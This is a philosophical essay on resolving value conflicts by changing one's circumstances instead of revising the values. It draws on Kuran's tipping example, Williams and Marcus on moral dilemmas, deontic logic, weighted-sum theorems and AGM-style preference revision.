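# Resolving conflicting values by changing the world instead of revising the values

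## What it means for an agent's values to conflict

An agent's values conflict when none of the options open to it satisfies them all. The conflict depends on the options as well as the values, so an agent can sometimes end it by changing its circumstances until one option satisfies every value it started with. Philosophers and economists usually focus on the values, asking which matters more, which should give way, and whether a rational agent may go on holding both.

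The economist Timur Kuran (1998), in *Moral overload and its alleviation*, gives the example of a traveller who eats at a roadside restaurant far from home. The bill is $13.64, and the diner thinks the waitress deserves the customary 15 percent tip. But the diner has only $5, $10 and $50 bills and is in too much of a hurry to wait for change from the $50. The diner leaves $15, less than the full tip requires, and briefly feels a bit guilty. Kuran attributes the guilt to conscience rather than fear of disapproval, since the diner will probably never see the waitress again.

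A 15 percent tip on $13.64 is $2.05, which brings the total to $15.69. Leaving $15 gives the waitress $1.36, about 10 percent. A $1 bill would have removed the conflict. The diner could have left $16, which includes a tip of $2.36, a little over 17 percent, and walked out at once without changing any views about tipping or sleep.

Fairness and haste conflict here only because the diner also values not paying a $36.36 tip on a $13.64 dinner, which is too obvious for Kuran to state. Otherwise, the diner could leave the $50 bill and go. Kuran does not say how many bills of each kind the diner has. If the diner has one of each, these are the main options.

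| Option | Tip | At least 15 percent? | Leave at once? | No large overpayment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave $15 | $1.36 | no | yes | yes |
| Leave $50 | $36.36 | yes | yes | no |
| Pay with the $50 and wait for change | $2.05 | yes | no | yes |
| Leave $16 (needs a $1 bill) | $2.36 | yes | yes | yes |

Without the $1 bill, the diner can satisfy any two of the three values but not all three, so checking values in pairs can miss a conflict.

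### Satisfaction sets and feasible sets

A value, as the word is used here, is a standing standard by which an agent ranks outcomes or counts them as acceptable. Its satisfaction set contains all the possible states of the world that meet it. Write S₁ for the states in which the waitress gets at least 15 percent, S₂ for those in which the diner leaves at once, and S₃ for those in which the diner does not greatly overpay. The feasible set, or menu, contains the options open to the agent in its present circumstances. Call it F, and identify each option with the state it would bring about. The diner's values conflict because

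F ∩ S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ S₃ = ∅,

which means that nothing on the menu lies in all three satisfaction sets. The conflict is circumstantial, because S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ S₃ is not itself empty: leaving $16 lies in it. If S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ S₃ were empty, the conflict would be necessary, and no menu could help, since every menu draws on the same stock of possible states. World change means replacing F with some other feasible set F′ that does overlap with S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ S₃.

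A value that only ranks outcomes has no satisfaction set until someone specifies which outcomes are good enough. "At least 15 percent" specifies this, but "as much as possible for the waitress" does not. If only the very best outcome is good enough, far fewer states satisfy the value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) works with rankings and uses a stricter test, under which a set of rankings is free of conflict only if no two of them put any pair of alternatives in opposite orders. The diner's values fail that test even when the diner has a $1 bill, because leaving $50 is still better than leaving $15 in terms of fairness and worse in terms of thrift. The extra bill gives the diner an option that satisfies both values, so the rankings still conflict but the conflict no longer affects the choice.

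### How much of the world has to change

In *On Conforming and Conflicting Values*, Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2019) describe a shopper who values both frugality and quality, choosing between a flimsy plastic table at $100 and a sturdy wooden one at $200. Buying the plastic table promotes frugality but goes against quality. If the shop takes 50 percent off the wooden table, buying it promotes both values, so they no longer conflict. The paper contrasts this with "inherently conflicting" values, where any action in any state either promotes one value and goes against the other or affects neither. Its examples are a free versus a regulated economy, and the pro-life and pro-choice positions on abortion.

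Values can conflict inherently in this sense without conflicting necessarily. The two ends of a seesaw always move in opposite directions, but both can be at an acceptable height when the plank is level. Similarly, a legislator who wants markets to be free enough and also regulated enough may find a law that satisfies both standards, but no law will satisfy a legislator who wants as much freedom and as much regulation as possible.

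Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, a paper on robots with several values, give a more finely graded definition. Their agent has a set of values, a starting state, and an "action theory", which lists what each action makes true or false and under what conditions. The values conflict if no plan of any length satisfies them all from that starting state. The conflict is "physical" if no plan does so from any possible starting state, and "logical" if no plan does so from any starting state under any action theory. Only a logical conflict is necessary in the sense defined above. The diner's conflict is much milder, since starting with one more bill in the wallet would end it. An agent in a physical conflict can still look for a way out, but it has to change what its actions can do, perhaps with a new tool, because no other starting state will help.

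Because the definition of Grandi and colleagues allows plans "of any length", the diner would have faced no conflict if someone at the next table could have broken the $50 in a few seconds. A two-step plan would then have satisfied every value. If the menu of options includes only what the diner can do immediately, asking the neighbour counts as a very small world change. So the border between choosing from a menu and changing it depends on how many steps ahead the menu extends.

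An agent may gain little from the fact that some possible state satisfies all its values. A criminal defence lawyer must keep a client's disclosures confidential but must also be candid with the court, which includes reporting the client's perjury. The lawyer can honour both duties in a world where clients never commit perjury. McConnell (1988) discusses this case in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts* in connection with the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus's test of consistency. Under this test, rules are consistent if people can obey them all in some possible world. McConnell points out that knowing about such a world does not help a lawyer who faces the conflict in this one. Changing the world is a practical option only if there is a coherent region, which is a set of circumstances that the agent can reach and in which it can meet all its values together and keep meeting them.

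It is easy to misjudge what sort of conflict two values are in. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke describes a couple planning a honeymoon. One wants the sea, the other wants the mountains, and they cannot afford both. She calls it metaphysically impossible, "given the circumstances", to satisfy both preferences, and concludes that one or both should change. But the circumstance is a shortage of money, and a cheap stretch of mountainous coast might satisfy them both. The opposite mistake is to suppose that every conflict has a way out of this kind. The Delft Design for Values Institute says in *Values Never Conflict, Only Practices Do* that values themselves never conflict, only the practices in which people embed them. This is sensible advice for designers, since it keeps them looking for a better design, but it is false as a general claim, because a parent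 who wants each of two children to be taller than the other has values that no practice could reconcile.

### Cycles, gaps and changes of mind

People also call preferences inconsistent for reasons other than an agent being unable to satisfy all its values together. Changing the world does less to solve these other problems, though it can often keep them from mattering.

Cyclic preferences are one kind of value conflict: an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. The buyer prefers box 1 to box 2 only for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 only for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 only for its blue ball. If she must take one of the three, her preferences cannot guide the choice, because whichever box she takes, she prefers another. If the shop sells box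 3 to somebody else, she takes box 1. If it sells box 1 instead, she takes box 2. Removing a box hides the cycle, but it also decides the outcome, and her preferences don't determine which box should be removed. Adding a fourth box that she prefers to all the others works better, because she can choose it even though the cycle among the other three remains.

An agent's preferences are incomplete, or have a gap, when it neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. An indifferent person would take whichever option came with an extra dollar, while someone with a gap may find that the dollar doesn't make the choice any easier. The encyclopedia's example is a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be better or worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Some gaps close with more information or reflection, but others never do. A gap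 is not a desire that the world could satisfy, but circumstances determine whether it causes any trouble. Nobody has to choose between the pyramids and the pandas as long as both are safe. Similarly, a person who prefers one of five available objects to all the rest has no need to rank the other four.

Preferences can also change over time. A person might want in the evening to get up at six the next day, but want to keep sleeping when six comes. Both preferences are about the same morning, so no state of the world satisfies both. Putting the alarm clock on the far side of the room satisfies the evening preference but not the morning one. Preferences about different periods are easier to satisfy together. A person who wants to live in a city at twenty-five and in the country at sixty can do both by moving.

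### Direction of fit

Philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by what they call direction of fit. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, quote the standard illustration, which comes from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a shop with a shopping list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the purchases don't match the list, the mistake is in what the man bought, but if they don't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. Beliefs are like the record because people correct them to match the world, while desires are like the list because people satisfy them by making the world match. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* makes the same distinction by describing beliefs as true or false and desires as satisfied or unsatisfied.

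On the most widely held theory of desire, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) presents it, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Zinke defines a preference as satisfied exactly when its content is the case, whether or not the person knows, so satisfaction in this sense is not a feeling. The melody on the car radio ended the diner's guilt but did not satisfy the diner's value, because the waitress was still 69 cents short.

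Sobel and Copp doubt that direction of fit can define belief and desire. The philosopher Michael Smith proposes that a belief tends to disappear when the person has a perception to the contrary, while a desire tends to last and to dispose the person to change things. Sobel and Copp's counterexample is a football fan who wants the 49ers to win but stops wanting it whenever the team does badly. Her desire disappears when the facts go against it, as a belief should. Similarly, a settled contentment with never having seen Paris would tend to drive out the desire to see it. They also argue that Smith's definition is circular if the perception has to amount to a belief, and that if the perception is a mere appearance, people can dismiss it as an illusion and keep their belief.

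These objections count against a definition, but resolving conflicts does not require one. It is enough that a desire is not mistaken merely because it is unsatisfied, whereas a belief that contradicts the facts is mistaken. The fan and the contented non-traveller do show that people can also close the gap between a desire and the world by changing the desire. In Zinke's example, someone who prefers an apple and has a banana could get an apple or could come to prefer the banana. Direction of fit explains why getting the apple counts as satisfying the original preference, but not whether it is the better course.

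### Four responses to a conflict

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five common ways of dealing with conflicting preferences: convert them all to a single scale such as money, treat opposed preferences as cancelling out, go with the majority of them, weigh them intuitively, or modify at least one. The first four reach a verdict without changing the preferences, and all five leave the options as they are. An agent who can also change the options has four broad responses, any of which the diner could have made.

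- World change alters the feasible set and leaves the values as they are: the diner keeps a few $1 bills in the car.
- Reweighting changes how much each value counts when they compete: the diner comes to care more about fairness relative to sleep, and waits for the change.
- Pruning drops or weakens a value, or drops some of the comparisons it makes: the diner decides that 10 percent is a decent tip.
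- Toleration keeps the values and the circumstances and accepts that something will go unmet: the diner leaves $15 and feels guilty.

An agent can weigh two values against each other without changing how much weight it gives either. Kuran's diner weighs a fair tip against an earlier night and chooses the earlier night, but nothing suggests that the diner would have chosen differently the day before. The case is therefore one of toleration, and the diner's guilt is an instance of moral residue, the claim or regret left by a value that the agent had to set aside. Kuran's wider subject is moral overload, which *What Do We Have to Lose?* describes as a person's obligations exceeding their physical or financial resources.

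An agent can prune single comparisons as well as whole values. *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (2021), which adapts a standard theory of belief revision, describes an agent that must fit a new comparison into an existing ranking. Suppose the agent ranks option 1 above option 2 and option 2 above option 3, and then accepts that 3 is better than 1. Keeping all three comparisons would create a cycle, so to keep the new one it has to give up one of the old ones, and its choice shows which of those mattered less to it.

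It can be hard to tell from a single choice whether an agent has pruned a value or tolerated the conflict. Grandi and colleagues suggest that an agent in a conflict might "temporarily forget" some values until it can satisfy the rest. During that time, the agent acts as if it had dropped those values for good, and the difference appears only later. At the next restaurant, with a wallet full of $1 bills, a diner who tolerated the conflict will go back to leaving 15 percent, while one who pruned the value will still leave 10.

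## Conflicts caused by circumstances: Williams and Marcus

The shortage of $1 bills gave Kuran's diner no reason to think it was a mistake to want to leave a fair tip or have an early night. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *Ethical Consistency* (1965, reprinted in *Problems of the Self*) that most clashes between desires come from how the world happens to be, so discovering one does not show that either desire was mistaken. Clashes between beliefs are different, and he thought that moral philosophers had wrongly treated moral conflicts as if they were clashes of belief.

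### Clashing beliefs and clashing desires

Suppose a man believes that a certain politician became a minister in October 1964 and that she is a Conservative. The two beliefs don't contradict each other. But no Conservative became a minister that month, and once the man learns this, he has to doubt at least one of his beliefs about her.

Williams compares him with a thirsty, lazy man who is sitting comfortably while his drinks are somewhere else. This man might complain that he wants both to stay seated and to get up, which sounds like a contradiction, but he wants to get up only to get a drink. If somebody brought him one, he could have it without moving. "It is the world, not logic" that stands in his way, so his conflict is circumstantial. Describing the second desire as a desire for a drink makes it obvious which change would end the conflict.

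Learning that two beliefs conflict tends to weaken at least one of them, because to believe something is to believe that it is true. Conflicting desires are not weakened in this way, and the man in the chair is as thirsty as before. The difference persists after a decision. Someone who decides that the politician was not a Conservative no longer believes that he was, but a rejected desire can return as a desire for something similar, or as regret if it can no longer be satisfied. People can also regret losing a belief, as when a father finally stops believing that his son survived a shipwreck. Williams explains this regret by the father's desire for the belief to be true.

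Some conflicts of desire are harder to trace to a particular fact, as in his example of an Australian torn between a wintry Christmas in Austria and the familiar hot one at home. A person can also desire something and be averse to it. Someone who wants a job and also wants not to have it cannot satisfy both desires, whatever happens. But if the aversion is only to the long commute, the employer could end the conflict by letting the person work from home.

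This change removes the aversion instead of satisfying it. One could object that any conflict would end if one of the desires disappeared, but Williams replies that nothing is lost in this case, because avoiding a nuisance is no better than never having faced it. He doesn't extend this defence to removing desires in general, because he finds it implausible that a person with no desires is as well off as one who has many and satisfies them all. And if the same features both attract and repel a person, there is no separate nuisance to remove.

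### Moral residue

According to Williams, moral conflicts resemble conflicts of desire because the value that the agent does not act on can survive the decision. His extreme example is Agamemnon, who commands the Greek expedition against Troy in Aeschylus's tragedy and kills his daughter so that a goddess will let the fleet sail. Agamemnon might have had good reasons for killing her, such as his duties as a commander and the number of people who depended on him. But Williams writes that he lies awake afterwards "not because of a doubt, but because of a certainty", and that only "a glib moralist" would call this irrational.

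Moral residue keeps him awake, and it occurs in everyday cases too. Someone who breaks a promise for a good reason may regret it and try to make it up to the other person. A critic could say that this is just natural distress, like the distress of seeing someone in pain, and involves no thought of having failed in a duty. Williams answers that this explanation cannot work for promises, since a person who regrets breaking a promise as such must already think that promises matter morally. If the critic then calls the regret irrational, Williams is willing to accept that an admirable person is sometimes irrational.

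The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that a person in a moral conflict should modify at least one of the principles that led to it. Williams objects that a person who did this, and stood by the decision, could never face a conflict in a similar situation again. Modifying a principle is sometimes right, because some principles turn out to be naive. But the lesson may instead be "I ought not to get into situations of this kind". The reason to avoid them is that both duties really would apply.

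Dropping one of the values is also harder to justify in moral cases. A person may try to want less to avoid frustration, although Williams warns that anyone who takes this too far will miss out on having a life. But a person who believes that two moral claims are genuine cannot consistently decide to stop caring about them. Williams doesn't think that people can always escape moral conflicts by changing their circumstances either, and he concludes that these conflicts are "neither systematically avoidable, nor all soluble without remainder".

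### From a dilemma to a contradiction

Affirming both duties when nobody could fulfil both may seem to be a logical mistake. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, illustrates the problem with Mary, who has promised to meet one friend at the airport at 7 pm and another at a distant gym at the same time. Here A stands for meeting the first friend and B for meeting the second. O(A) means that Mary ought to do A, and ◇ means "it is possible that".

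| Line | Statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O(A) | Mary's promise to the first friend |
| 2 | O(B) | Mary's promise to the second friend |
| 3 | ¬◇(A ∧ B) | the distance between the airport and the gym |
| 4 | O(A ∧ B) | lines 1 and 2, by agglomeration |
| 5 | ¬O(A ∧ B) | line 3, by "ought implies can" |

Agglomeration is the principle that someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. "Ought implies can" is the principle that people are obliged to do only what they can do, so Mary has no obligation to be in two places at once. Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other. As with the diner's three values, any two of the ingredients are compatible, but someone who believes in dilemmas can accept either principle and not both.

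Williams rejects agglomeration, the principle that if someone ought to do each of two things, they ought to do both. Mary thinks that she ought to keep each of her two appointments, and she is able to keep either one, but she doesn't think that she ought to keep both. Many similar notions also fail to agglomerate. For example, Tom may want to marry Susan and want to marry Joan without wanting to marry both. Williams claims only that the principle isn't self-evident for "ought" and that moral thought looks more realistic without it, not that he has disproved it.

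Williams also considers how Mary might use "ought implies can" as an excuse. If she goes to the gym, she will be unable to get to the airport, so it will be false that she ought to be there. By the same reasoning, she could escape the airport promise by going to the cinema. Williams says it follows only that she can no longer go to the airport once she is at the gym. She can still say afterwards that she was right to think she ought to go to the airport.

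Beirlaen thinks rejecting agglomeration altogether goes too far. If the airport meeting were at 10 pm, Mary would naturally conclude that she ought to keep both appointments. He also borrows an example from the philosopher John Horty. By law, Smith ought either to fight in the army or to perform alternative service, and as a pacifist he ought not to fight. It seems to follow that he ought to perform alternative service, but the proof in standard deontic logic (the logic of obligation) needs agglomeration to combine the two premises. Beirlaen therefore keeps the principle for cases in which the agent can do both things. This blocks line 4 while Mary's appointments clash. If the first friend agrees to wait until 10 pm, the principle applies again and Mary ought to meet both.

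A second derivation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives in full, does not use agglomeration. If Mary goes to the gym, she necessarily stays away from the airport. If whatever an obligatory act necessarily brings with it is also obligatory, then line 2 implies that she ought to stay away from the airport, O(¬A). But if no act is both obligatory and forbidden, then line 1 implies ¬O(¬A), which contradicts O(¬A).

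According to the encyclopedia's entry, these two principles are more secure than agglomeration and "ought implies can", so rejecting agglomeration is not enough to save dilemmas. Williams had discussed a similar argument and found its first principle "less than compelling". An independent reason to doubt that principle is that a surgeon who ought to operate will necessarily leave a scar, but it is odd to say that the surgeon ought to leave one.

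Researchers have asked people without philosophical training about some of these principles. In one experiment in *Does ought imply can?*, 42 participants considered Jessica, who could not save both of two swimmers. 79 percent thought that she was not obligated to save both, and most of the nine who disagreed seemed to mean that she should try. This result is equally consistent with Williams's view and with the view that she only has to save one or the other. In contrast, *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* (Buckwalter and Turri, 2015) reports eight experiments in which participants repeatedly attributed moral obligations to people who could not fulfil them, contrary to "ought implies can".

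### Marcus's test and her second-order principle

Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980) that the rules behind a dilemma may be perfectly consistent. On the view she opposed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ruth Barcan Marcus* explains it, a moral code is inconsistent if there is any possible situation in which people cannot meet all its demands. Marcus requires much less, and the two tests differ in their quantifiers:

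- The usual test: for every possible world w, and every set of circumstances c in w, people can obey all the rules in c.
- Marcus's test: for some possible world w, and every set of circumstances c in w, people can obey all the rules in c.

Marcus takes her idea of consistency from logic, where sentences are consistent if they could all be true together. "It is raining" and "it is warm" are consistent even on a cold, dry day. A moral code passes her test only if there is a possible world in which duties never conflict, so a single afternoon without conflicts is not enough.

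Marcus adds a second-order principle about the conditions for obeying ordinary rules, such as those about promises and harm. She holds that we ought "to arrange our lives and institutions so as to minimize or avoid dilemmas". In her view, guilt after a dilemma is appropriate even when the dilemma wasn't our fault, because the duty we failed to fulfil was real. The guilt also gives us a motive to follow the second-order principle.

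This makes consistency something to work towards. Marcus thinks that when a dilemma arises, the code may need no repair and people should change the circumstances instead. Under the usual test, a dilemma reveals a fault in the code, and the remedy is to rank the rules or add exceptions. Her definition matters to the second-order principle because if the rules are consistent, some arrangement of the world would be free of conflicts. If they were inconsistent, rearranging the world might make conflicts rarer but could not eliminate them. She treats the principle as an ideal that guides action even though nobody can fully achieve it, since "the circumstances of the world conspire against us". Engineers have adopted the principle too, as teaching slides in 4TU's *engineering ethics* illustrate.

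It is hard to find a set of rules that fails Marcus's test. People could obey the duties to keep promises and to help the injured in a world where nobody gets hurt, or where nobody promises anything. McConnell observes that conflicts between people would never arise in a world with one inhabitant, and could be avoided if the only duties were to stay silent and celibate. One code that does fail belongs to a man in Williams's example, who thinks that he ought not to take part in any blood sport, as such, and that he ought to go foxhunting, as such. Passing the test therefore shows only that a conflict is not a necessary one, not that anyone could reach the conflict-free world or would want to live in it. The objection is right about the test, but people can follow the second-order principle without knowing how to reach a conflict-free world, because they often know how to make conflicts rarer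 in their current circumstances.

In *More about Moral Dilemmas* (1996), Marcus accepted that her principle is burdensome, and that trying to live without moral conflicts can interfere with living a rich life. Someone without friends, children or a job has few duties that could conflict, but she did not recommend living that way. She wanted people in politics who feel guilt and would try to avoid such conflicts, but are willing to take the moral risk of holding office.

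### Three cases

McConnell complained that a possible world without perjury is no help to a defence lawyer who owes both confidentiality and candour. He suggests that her code fails to give unique guidance because it recommends two incompatible actions. Greenspan (1983), discussing a doctor with two patients who need him equally, gives Marcus's answer that a code is not deficient as a guide to action if it also directs people to avoid such situations. But that guidance comes too late for a lawyer whose client has just lied under oath.

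A warning would have been more useful at their first meeting, when the lawyer could have told the client that she would report perjury, and so never have promised complete confidentiality. She would be just as committed to keeping the confidences she had promised to keep, but her promise would have been narrower. However, a client who has been warned may hold back facts that the defence needs. If the legal profession instead decided that confidentiality matters less than it had thought, it would be revising the value, not just changing the circumstances.

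Mary's conflict is the easiest of the three to prevent if she made her promises carelessly. She could have checked her diary, and she may still be able to phone one friend and ask to meet later. If neither friend can reschedule, she will have to break a promise and make it up to that friend. McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, does not count a conflict as a genuine dilemma if the agent caused it by doing wrong, for example by knowingly making incompatible promises. He says that if such conflicts were the only dilemmas, nobody would think moral reasoning was incoherent. But they are central for Marcus's purposes because the agent could have avoided them.

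The third case comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A guard in a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie to choose which of her two children he will kill. If she refuses, he will kill both. Ranking her moral rules would not help, because she has the same duty to save each child. The duty still passes Marcus's test, since parents in a world without such guards could protect all their children. But Marcus's account of what guilt is for fits Sophie badly, because she could not have arranged her life to avoid this choice, and nothing she learns from her guilt will be of any use.

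The second-order principle covers institutions as well as individual lives, so in Sophie's case it applies mainly to other people, who might have prevented or closed the camps. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, finds it plausible that the guard was so diabolical partly because he deliberately put her in a dilemma. If so, he did the opposite of what Marcus's principle requires.

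Less extreme cases arise in public policy, where the people who face a conflict may not be the ones who could have prevented it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments had to weigh slowing infections against protecting jobs, and tracing infected people against respecting their privacy. *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic* argues that earlier decisions, such as cuts to healthcare budgets, had made these dilemmas more likely. A minister could not undo the cuts during the crisis, but could change the budget afterwards. This approach also has limits. *Moral distress*, which discusses the distress nurses and others feel when they cannot do what seems right, argues that people must to some extent accept distress caused by moral dilemmas instead of expecting a remedy.

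### Those who deny that there are dilemmas

Many of the best-known moral philosophers have thought that nobody is ever forced to do wrong through no fault of their own. Sayre-McCord lists Aquinas, Kant, Mill, Sidgwick and Ross among them. Kant held that two opposite rules cannot both be necessary, so at most one is a duty. Mill thought that if there were several ultimate principles, people would need a further one to settle conflicts between them. Ross thought that only "prima facie" duties conflict, meaning considerations that would settle what to do if nothing outweighed them.

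Philosophers who deny that there are genuine moral dilemmas can still explain moral residue. McConnell distinguishes remorse, which is appropriate only if a person has done wrong, from regret, which is appropriate whenever something good is lost. Insisting that a person in a conflict should feel remorse therefore assumes that the conflict is a genuine dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg with too little anaesthetic. She regrets the pain but rightly does not think that she has done wrong. Guilt is also unreliable evidence of wrongdoing. A careful driver who kills a child on a sled may feel terrible guilt without being at fault, and most people would find it disturbing if he felt none.

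Hard cases don't prove that dilemmas exist either. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between looking after his mother and joining the Free French. Perhaps nobody knows which duty was stronger, but McConnell points out that historians who can't decide between two hypotheses don't conclude that there is no right answer. This reply doesn't work for Sophie, whose reasons for saving each child seem exactly equal. Opponents of dilemmas usually say that she ought to save one child or the other, just as someone who can reach only one of two drowning people ought to save either. The encyclopedia notes that some find this less convincing when every option is forbidden, and it counts Sophie's case among these.

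The disagreement is partly about the word "ought". In a Tanner Lecture, Hare imagines that he has promised his children a picnic but decides that, all things considered, he ought to show a friend round the colleges. He infers that in some sense he ought not to take the children. Williams can accept this, because he distinguishes the "ought" of a moral claim from the "ought" in "What ought I to do?" A friend could answer that question with "go to the pictures and give morality a rest", and this advice would leave the moral claims unchanged. Sayre-McCord argues that the derivations do not settle the matter, since defenders of dilemmas can consistently reject at least one premise in each.

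People who side with the deniers still have a reason to follow Marcus's second-order principle. McConnell allows that a person can regret living in a world where only bad options are open. If Mary's promise to the friend at the gym overrides her promise to the friend at the airport, she does nothing wrong by going to the gym. But the friend at the airport is still waiting, and Mary could have prevented that by checking her diary.

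## Revising the values: reweighting, pruning and adapting

Marcus's advice to prevent conflicts does not help someone who is already in one and cannot change the circumstances in time. That person can still revise the values. There are fairly definite procedures for doing so, but each requires an input that the values do not determine, such as a set of weights.

### Reweighting and the weighted-sum theorem

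An agent that trades its values off consistently behaves as if it were adding them up. The economist John Harsanyi proved this in 1955 for an observer judging what is best for a society, and the proof works equally well for one agent with several values. As Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) explain, Harsanyi assumed that the observer and the individuals all rank risky options by expected utility. He also assumed the Pareto principle, under which the observer agrees with the individuals whenever they are unanimous. If values take the place of individuals, the agent's overall utility is, apart from a constant,

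U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where uᵢ is how good an option is by value i, and no weight wᵢ is negative. So an agent that satisfies the expected-utility axioms, and never picks an option that is worse by every value, acts as if it were maximising a weighted sum.

There are four axioms. The agent can compare any two options (completeness). If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C (transitivity). If it prefers A to B and B to C, then it likes some gamble between A and C exactly as much as B (continuity). If it prefers A to B, it still prefers A when both are mixed with the same chance of a third outcome (independence).

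The essay *A fungibility theorem* reaches a similar result for people who don't yet obey these axioms. It assumes that a person can choose between plans at random and has a plan that can't be improved on one value without getting worse on another. Each plan can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its expected scores on the values. Because the person can randomise, the points form a shape with no dents, and this plan lies on its outer edge. A flat surface can touch the shape at that point without cutting into it, and the tilt of the surface gives the weights. The companion post, *Proof of fungibility theorem*, points out that the list of values has to be finite and that the theorem doesn't guarantee that such a plan exists.

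Suppose a violinist values playing and time with her family, and scores three options on each.

| Option | Playing | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Go on tour | 10 | 0 |
| Join the local orchestra | 7 | 7 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 10 |

If w is the weight on playing and 1 − w the weight on family, the orchestra scores 7 whatever w is, the tour scores 10w and staying at home scores 10(1 − w). She should join the orchestra if w is between 0.3 and 0.7, tour if it is higher, and stay at home if it is lower. All three choices are consistent with the theorem's assumptions, and the theorem doesn't determine which weight she should use. "Equal weights" has no meaning until she fixes the units, because doubling all the family scores and halving the weight on family leaves the ranking unchanged.

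The list of values also has to be complete. If the orchestra scored only 4 on each value, tossing a coin to choose between touring and staying at home would have an expected score of 5 on each, so the coin toss would beat the orchestra however she weighted the two values. But she might sensibly want a life with some of both, which the coin toss can't give her. Then she has a third value, balance, which she could measure by the lower of the two scores. The orchestra gets 4 for balance and the coin toss gets 0 whichever way it lands, so with equal weights the orchestra wins by 12 to 10.

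Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that if an agent violates the Pareto principle by no more than some fixed amount, its overall utility stays within half that amount of a weighted sum.

More seriously, the weights can depend on which options are available. Suppose the violinist always takes the most evenly balanced option, so she joins the orchestra. The next year she can't afford to stay at home, but the tour now lets families come along for part of it, which raises its family score to 6. She joins the orchestra again. Her first choice implies that w is at least 0.3, but her second implies that it is at most 0.25. Someone inferring her weights from her choices would conclude that she had come to care less about playing, when only her options had changed.

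A commenter on *A fungibility theorem* makes this objection in general terms: an agent can avoid wasteful choices on every menu without having any fixed set of weights. The reply is that the agent should choose a plan for all the menus it might face before it knows which one it will get. If the violinist thinks the two menus are equally likely, her rule gives her an expected 7 on each value. She could instead plan to go on tour if families can come, and otherwise to draw lots, with a 4/7 chance of the orchestra and a 3/7 chance of staying at home. That plan keeps her expected 7 for playing and raises family to about 7.14. The commenter answers that the weights now depend on how likely she thinks each menu is, so the argument doesn't single out one set of weights. *A fungibility theorem* accepts in an addendum that which plans count as improvements depends heavily on the person's beliefs.

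Weights make the agent's decisions easier because the ratio between them sets how much playing an hour with her family is worth, and she can apply that rate everywhere. But reweighting gives her no new options. If she raises w from 0.5 to 0.8, she switches from the orchestra to the tour, gaining 3 points of playing and losing 7 of family. The switch raises her weighted score from 7 to 8 under the new weights but lowers it from 7 to 5 under the old ones, and she can't tell from either set whether she was right to change them.

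She would not have this difficulty if the tour had let families come and all her other options had stayed open. Her best available score would have risen from 7 to 8 under the old weights and from 8 to 9.2 under the new ones. More generally, adding an option never lowers the best weighted sum, whatever the weights are, as long as the old options remain and adding the new one requires no sacrifice.

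### Pruning a preference order

Logicians have studied a similar problem about beliefs. Someone who accepts news that contradicts their beliefs has to give up some of them, but should keep as many as possible. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, calls this minimal change. The best-known theory of it is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson.

Haret and Wallner apply the theory to rankings in *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*. In their example, a streaming service believes a user prefers an arthouse film to a biopic and the biopic to a comedy. The user then says the comedy is better than the arthouse film, which creates a cycle.

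One natural repair is to choose the new ranking that reverses the fewest pairs in the old one. But two rankings tie, because moving the comedy to the top and moving the arthouse film to the bottom each reverse two pairs. Haret and Wallner prove that the same tie arises under any measure of distance between rankings that meets four mild conditions, such as being the same in both directions.

They break the tie with a ranking of the comparisons, following the economist Amartya Sen's suggestion that people can have preferences about their preferences. Suppose there is also a documentary, which the user likes least, and that preferring the arthouse film to the biopic is more important than preferring the biopic to the comedy. The service then proceeds as follows.

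1. It accepts the new comparison, which puts the comedy above the arthouse film.
2. It keeps every old comparison that plays no part in the cycle, so all three films stay above the documentary.
3. It takes the old comparisons in the cycle in order of importance, and restores each one unless that would complete the cycle. The arthouse film goes back above the biopic. Putting the biopic back above the comedy would complete the cycle, so the service drops that comparison.

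The new order is comedy, arthouse film, biopic, documentary. If the other comparison had been more important, the biopic would have come first. If the two comparisons had been equally important, the version of the procedure in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* would have dropped both, leaving the user's preferences incomplete, with no preference between the biopic and either the comedy or the arthouse film.

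This procedure always favours the newest comparison, which suits a service taking instructions from a customer better than a person who is undecided. Someone who suddenly finds they prefer C to A may have more reason to distrust that preference than the two older ones. *From Doyle to AGM* also discusses "non-prioritized" revision, in which new information does not automatically take priority.

With more options, cycles can overlap, and dropping one comparison may break several at once. The pseudonymous researcher niplav (2023) has compared ways of making such preferences consistent. The full study, *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, shows that finding a consistent ranking with the fewest changes is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The proof uses Slater's problem, the NP-hard task of ranking the players in a round-robin tournament so that as few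 results as possible go against the ranking. A fast way to repair preferences would also solve Slater's problem quickly. An agent with five options can check all 120 rankings, but with twenty options there are about 2.4 billion billion.

### One cycle, two repairs

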